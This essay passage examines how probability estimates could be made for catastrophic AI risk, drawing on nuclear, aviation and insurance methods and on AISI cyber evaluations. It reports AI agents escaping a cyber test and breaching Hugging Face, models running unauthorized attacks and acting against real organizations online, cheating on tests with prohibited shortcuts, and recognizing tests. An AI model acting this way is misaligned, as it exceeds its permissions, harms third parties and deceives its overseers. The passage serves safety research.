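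The framework is a spreadsheet, which was an alpha version in initial user testing when Wisakanto and colleagues described it. Experts from high-risk industries reviewed it and liked how it splits up scenarios and documents assumptions, but suggested that assessors do calibration exercises first. Their approval is evidence that the procedure is clear, but it can't show that two teams would reach similar answers or that either would be right.

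In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a review led by the non-profit SaferAI, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probability estimates with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely the event is. For example, a rule may require a reactor to survive the break of its largest pipe, so that its safety doesn't rest entirely on an estimate of how often pipes break.

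The deterministic half of nuclear regulation is harder to apply to AI than the probabilistic half, because developers train AI models instead of designing their inner workings and so can seldom guarantee what a model will never do. Touzet and colleagues call for research into AI that developers can prove safe. Until such AI exists, a regulator who adopted only the probabilistic half would rely on tail estimates more heavily than nuclear regulators do, with less evidence to support them.

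Touzet and colleagues also credit risk modelling with part of the safety gains in nuclear power and aviation. That is plausible, but those industries also learned from accidents and bought better equipment. NASA made little use of probabilistic risk assessment for years, and the Shuttle still became safer. The review's proposal for AI has not been tried. Under it, developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance.

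### Losses borrowed from other risks

When there are no data on AI failures, an analyst can borrow a distribution from a similar process. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, calls this a lookalike distribution. His example is a warehouse that replaces ordinary picking robots with AI-driven ones. The analyst starts with the known distribution of delays for the old robots and adds a small chance ε of an extreme failure:

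P(loss above t) = (1 − ε) × P(ordinary loss above t) + ε × P(extreme loss above t)

Extreme losses follow a generalized Pareto distribution, whose shape parameter ξ sets how slowly the tail thins out. The analyst refits the parameters as data on the AI robots arrive. The formula can represent a technology that makes fewer everyday mistakes but occasionally fails far worse, a pattern that an average error rate would hide.

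The borrowed data describe only ordinary losses, so the analyst has to choose ε and ξ by judgement. Suppose extreme failures happen once in 1,000 uses, with a typical scale of $1 million. If ξ is 0.5, about one extreme failure in 2,600 costs more than $100 million. If ξ is 1, about one in 100 does, and the average loss is infinite. The analyst would need around 40 extreme failures, or 40,000 uses, to tell the two values apart with reasonable confidence. A company could record that many extreme warehouse delays, but nobody could record that many catastrophes. Perrier demonstrated the method on a simulated delivery business, so it has not yet predicted any real AI losses.

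Insurers offer another precedent, because they sometimes price events that have never happened. Under a US terrorism insurance program, the government asks them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive bomb in Atlanta, with the street corner and wind specified. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes doing this routinely for AI. One team would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and a separate team of underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. The paper divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined, and those nobody has thought of. Each round of scenario writing would move some from the third group to the second.

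In a mathematical model, under reasonable assumptions about costs, the process gives better estimates than relying on past events alone. That baseline is easy to beat for AI, because it puts the risk of any catastrophe that has not yet occurred at zero. The terrorism exercise is also a precedent for only half of the task, since it estimates what an insurer would lose if the bomb exploded but not how likely the explosion is. Insurers can work out that loss from street maps and policies, as asteroid analysts work out casualties from a census. The estimated frequency of an AI catastrophe would still come from judgement.

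### A record that goes out of date

All these proposals assume that an estimate stays useful long enough for someone to act on it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has repeatedly had to revise its own estimates. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and two later models exceeded both trends. Task length would grow 2.8-fold in a year if it doubled every eight months, and 5.9-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months.

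Behaviour can change as quickly as skill. In September 2026 AISI reported on simulations in which a model could attack software outside the scope of its task, although nobody had asked it to. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to block these attacks, so the figures are not rates for the public version. But an analyst who had used Sol's rate to estimate Astra's would have underestimated it by a factor of almost five.

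AISI also spent five months building a simulated company network with strong defences, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Twelve successes out of 12 imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78%. The estimated probability of success at this one stage therefore rose from close to zero to close to one within a few model releases.

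Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons not to apply that rate to real companies. The network had no human defenders, some protections were off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still advised organizations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

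Rapid change weakens even a spotless safety record. Suppose the rate of severe accidents has doubled at regular intervals for as long as AI has existed. The number of accidents expected so far is then

current rate × doubling time ÷ ln 2

If the accident rate doubles every 4.7 months, the whole history counts for no more than 6.8 months at today's rate. By the 3/T rule, a record without a severe accident would then show only that the current rate is below about five a year, no matter how far back the record goes. If the rate were constant, five years without a severe accident would give a limit of 0.6 a year. Nobody has shown that accidents increase in step with the length of cyber tasks, and they may well increase more slowly. But the example shows why an analyst can't treat years of experience with weaker models as years of experience with the current one.

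Researchers can estimate the risk again with each new model, and for some stages this is cheap. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so repeating all 12 runs would cost about $2,000. Re-estimation helps much less with the later stages, such as whether defenders would notice an attack or how much damage would follow, because there are few new observations. Also, once models succeed every time, the test can no longer detect further progress, and AISI needs a harder network.

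### The path into Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a breach by autonomous AI agents. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its cybersecurity tests. Carlsmith and Bates had both published chains of events with probabilities by then, but neither chain describes this path. Carlsmith's involves dangerous systems that have already been deployed, but these agents were still being tested. Bates's starts with AGI. The closest match is the percentage point or two that Carlsmith would add for scenarios outside his premises, such as an accidental release.

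The bow-tie model posted in June 2026 includes monitoring as a barrier against AI that pretends to be aligned. This barrier is broad enough to cover many kinds of escape, but the calculation has no separate step for an AI breaking out of a test. An earlier paper by Wisakanto and colleagues mentioned unrestricted internet access and the bypassing of security controls as examples of hazards. An assessor could have combined these into a path for such an escape, but that paper gives no probability for it.

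Researchers knew about part of the path. In March 2026 AISI introduced a benchmark to measure whether AI agents can break out of a sandbox, the closed environment in which developers run them. But the published chains did not include the possibility that the safety test itself could start the accident. Reactor analysts had a similar gap in their models until they included shut-down reactors.

The omission shows the drawback of making a chain more specific. Researchers can test the steps in a detailed attack scenario, but the scenario will probably leave out the next surprise. A broad premise such as "some deployed systems seek power and cause great damage" leaves out relatively little, but nobody can measure its probability. An analyst can use both and check the sum of the detailed estimates against the broad one, though that check is a matter of judgement. Because the breach was not a catastrophe,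 the omission does not show how much anyone underestimated the risk of one.

Developers have since widened their lists of scenarios. By September 2026, OpenAI had written that it had to guard against severe cyber harm from Astra through both malicious users and unauthorized action by the model. The Shuttle program likewise gave a scenario its proper weight after it had occurred.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that classical PRA assumes analysts can broadly identify in advance the ways a system can fail, and says the method fits AI poorly unless it is adapted considerably. Carpenter and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can list all the relevant events, which leaves probabilities without a firm basis. But the lists for reactors are also incomplete, and the NRC still finds its models useful. The lists for AI differ only in how much they leave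 out, which nobody knows. Wide uncertainty bands don't solve this, because they cover only the scenarios on the list. The Shuttle's multiplier for unknown risks doesn't help either, because it came from hazards that engineers had already identified.

### Attackers, copies and models that recognize a test

An attacker, unlike a mechanical fault, seeks out the worst case. Suppose a company has ten ways in, and an intruder has a 50% chance of getting through one and a 1% chance of getting through each of the others. An attacker who picks at random succeeds about 6% of the time, while one who knows the weak point succeeds half the time. The defences are the same in both cases, so testing them isn't enough to estimate the probability of a break-in. Attackers also share and automate what they learn. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that finds ways around the safeguards of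 the best-defended AI systems and works on many different requests. Once such a technique becomes known, the attack success rates a developer measured earlier are too low.

Copies of one AI model share the same flaws, so they may fail together. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving on a given day. The expected number of failures that day is one, whether or not the copies fail together. If they fail independently, the chance that ten or more misbehave on the same day is about one in nine million. If they all react to the same trigger in the same way, that chance rises to 1 in 1,000, and all 1,000 copies misbehave at once. The children who ate from one lot of beef also shared a source of risk, but AI agents can influence one another as well. Wisakanto and colleagues list harmful coordination between AI systems as a hazard that tests of a single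 agent would miss.

Different models can share weaknesses too. AISI checked whether five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated on cybersecurity tests, for example by using prohibited shortcuts. The Decoder reports that all five did, at rates from 7.8% to 14.1% over 475 runs each. A developer who uses one model to supervise another therefore can't multiply their failure rates as if they were independent. Reactor analysts can account for common causes by including the share of a component's failures that strike several components together. The same method would work for AI, but no one knows that share for AI models.

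The last of these obstacles has no close parallel in the older cases. A diesel generator behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but an AI model may act differently if it detects signs of a test. AISI calls this the main limitation of its result for Astra. In another experiment, AISI put an AI agent in a sandbox and took measures to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

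The effect on an estimate is easy to write down:

rate in tests = a × rate when the model recognizes a test + (1 − a) × rate when it does not

where a is the share of runs in which it recognizes the test. Suppose a was one half for Astra. The observed 29.2% would then be consistent with any rate from zero to 58% in the runs it took to be real. The model might attack more freely because it realizes that nobody can be hurt, or behave better because it expects people to read the transcript. Running the test 10,000 times would pin down the 29.2% and leave this range as wide as before. Researchers can narrow it by making simulations more realistic or by comparing test results with behaviour in ordinary use, where harmless violations of the rules may be common enough to count.

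### What incidents can be used for

Incidents provide some evidence from outside the simulations. During one AISI cyber test, agents took unauthorized action on the live internet against real people and organizations. AISI ran the task 122 times with several models and found such behaviour in ten runs, or 8%. Because there were so few runs, the 95% interval is wide, from about 4% to 15%.

This count is better than most precursor records because the number of harmless runs is known exactly. A list of newspaper reports gives no rate, because nobody knows how many AI agents worked on the internet without incident in the same period. But the rate here is for one task under unusual conditions. OpenAI, whose model was involved in two of the 19 unauthorized actions, points out that AISI had allowed live internet access and had not told the agents how they could use it. AISI agrees that this may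 have contributed. The other 17 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, but that is little evidence about the two models' relative safety without the number of runs for each.

To get from this count to a risk of serious harm, an analyst needs the conditional probability that each incident would have become much worse. A plant model provides this for reactors, but there is no equivalent for AI agents. If the probability was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million for each of the ten runs, the precursor method gives a risk between about 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 12 million per run. Almost all of the uncertainty in that range comes from the conditional probability rather than the count.

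One kind of precursor may also be a poor guide to another. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at nearly the same rate in AISI's tests, 11.4% and 12.6%, but GPT-5.5 never completed a simulated attack, while Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs. Counting incidents is still worthwhile because it can reveal paths that nobody had modelled, as the Hugging Face breach did. AISI used earlier incidents to design its simulations of Astra, and says that spotting failures with no precedent remains an open problem.

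### Ranking without totals

Some of these difficulties matter less if the analyst only wants to know which of two risks is larger. An error that multiplies both estimates by the same factor cancels out, as it did in the comparison of ordinary and tenderized steak. If Astra attempts 4.6 times as many unauthorized attacks as Sol, and the later stages are equally likely for both models, Astra's risk through this path is 4.6 times as high, however uncertain those stages are.

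The later stages are probably not equal, though, because a more capable model may also be better at completing an attack and avoiding detection, which would raise the ratio. The ranking can also depend on the test. OpenAI reports that in its alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. AISI found the opposite in its simulations. Both results can be correct, because a model can break fewer rules across a broad range of tasks and still be more dangerous in one tempting situation. Which ranking matters depends on how often that situation arises in real use, which neither test measures.

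Rankings are more trustworthy when they compare safeguards for one model in one scenario. If a developer simulates the same attack with and without monitoring, most of the unknown factors are the same in both runs. The comparison could show that monitoring stops nine attacks in ten, even if the number of attacks per year is unknown to within a factor of 1,000. Deciding whether the remaining tenth is acceptable would still require an absolute estimate.

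### Who asks for numbers

Regulators in older industries set absolute limits. Wisakanto and colleagues cite aviation standards that require the probability of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compares a reactor's mean core damage frequency with a numerical limit.

Rules for AI are less definite. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on the developers who sign it to model systemic risks, as Touzet and colleagues report, but a risk model need not produce a probability. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), risk management standards let people express risk in words, scores or numbers, depending on the purpose. The paper also says that risk modelling for the most advanced AI "remains nascent".

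Developers mostly rely on thresholds for what a model can do. OpenAI decided that Astra had reached its "critical" level for cybersecurity after the model built working attacks on hardened software. This judgement covers one early stage of the chain leading to harm, and OpenAI could make it without estimating how often anyone would carry out such an attack or how much harm it would do. Touzet and colleagues object that capability scores should feed into a risk estimate rather than replace it. The advantage of a capability threshold is that outsiders can repeat the test, which they could not do for a claimed 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe.

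Neither the code, as Touzet and colleagues describe it, nor OpenAI's threshold sets a numerical limit on the probability of catastrophe from an AI model. A regulator setting one would also have to decide how to treat the worst outcomes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that their systems are safe, points out that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. Multiplying infinite severity by any probability above zero gives an infinite risk, so a model with a one in a billion chance of causing extinction would score the same as one with a one in ten chance. Aviation's approach avoids this by limiting the probability of catastrophe directly. A regulator could easily write a limit of one in a billion into a rule for AI, but no developer could currently show that a model meets it.
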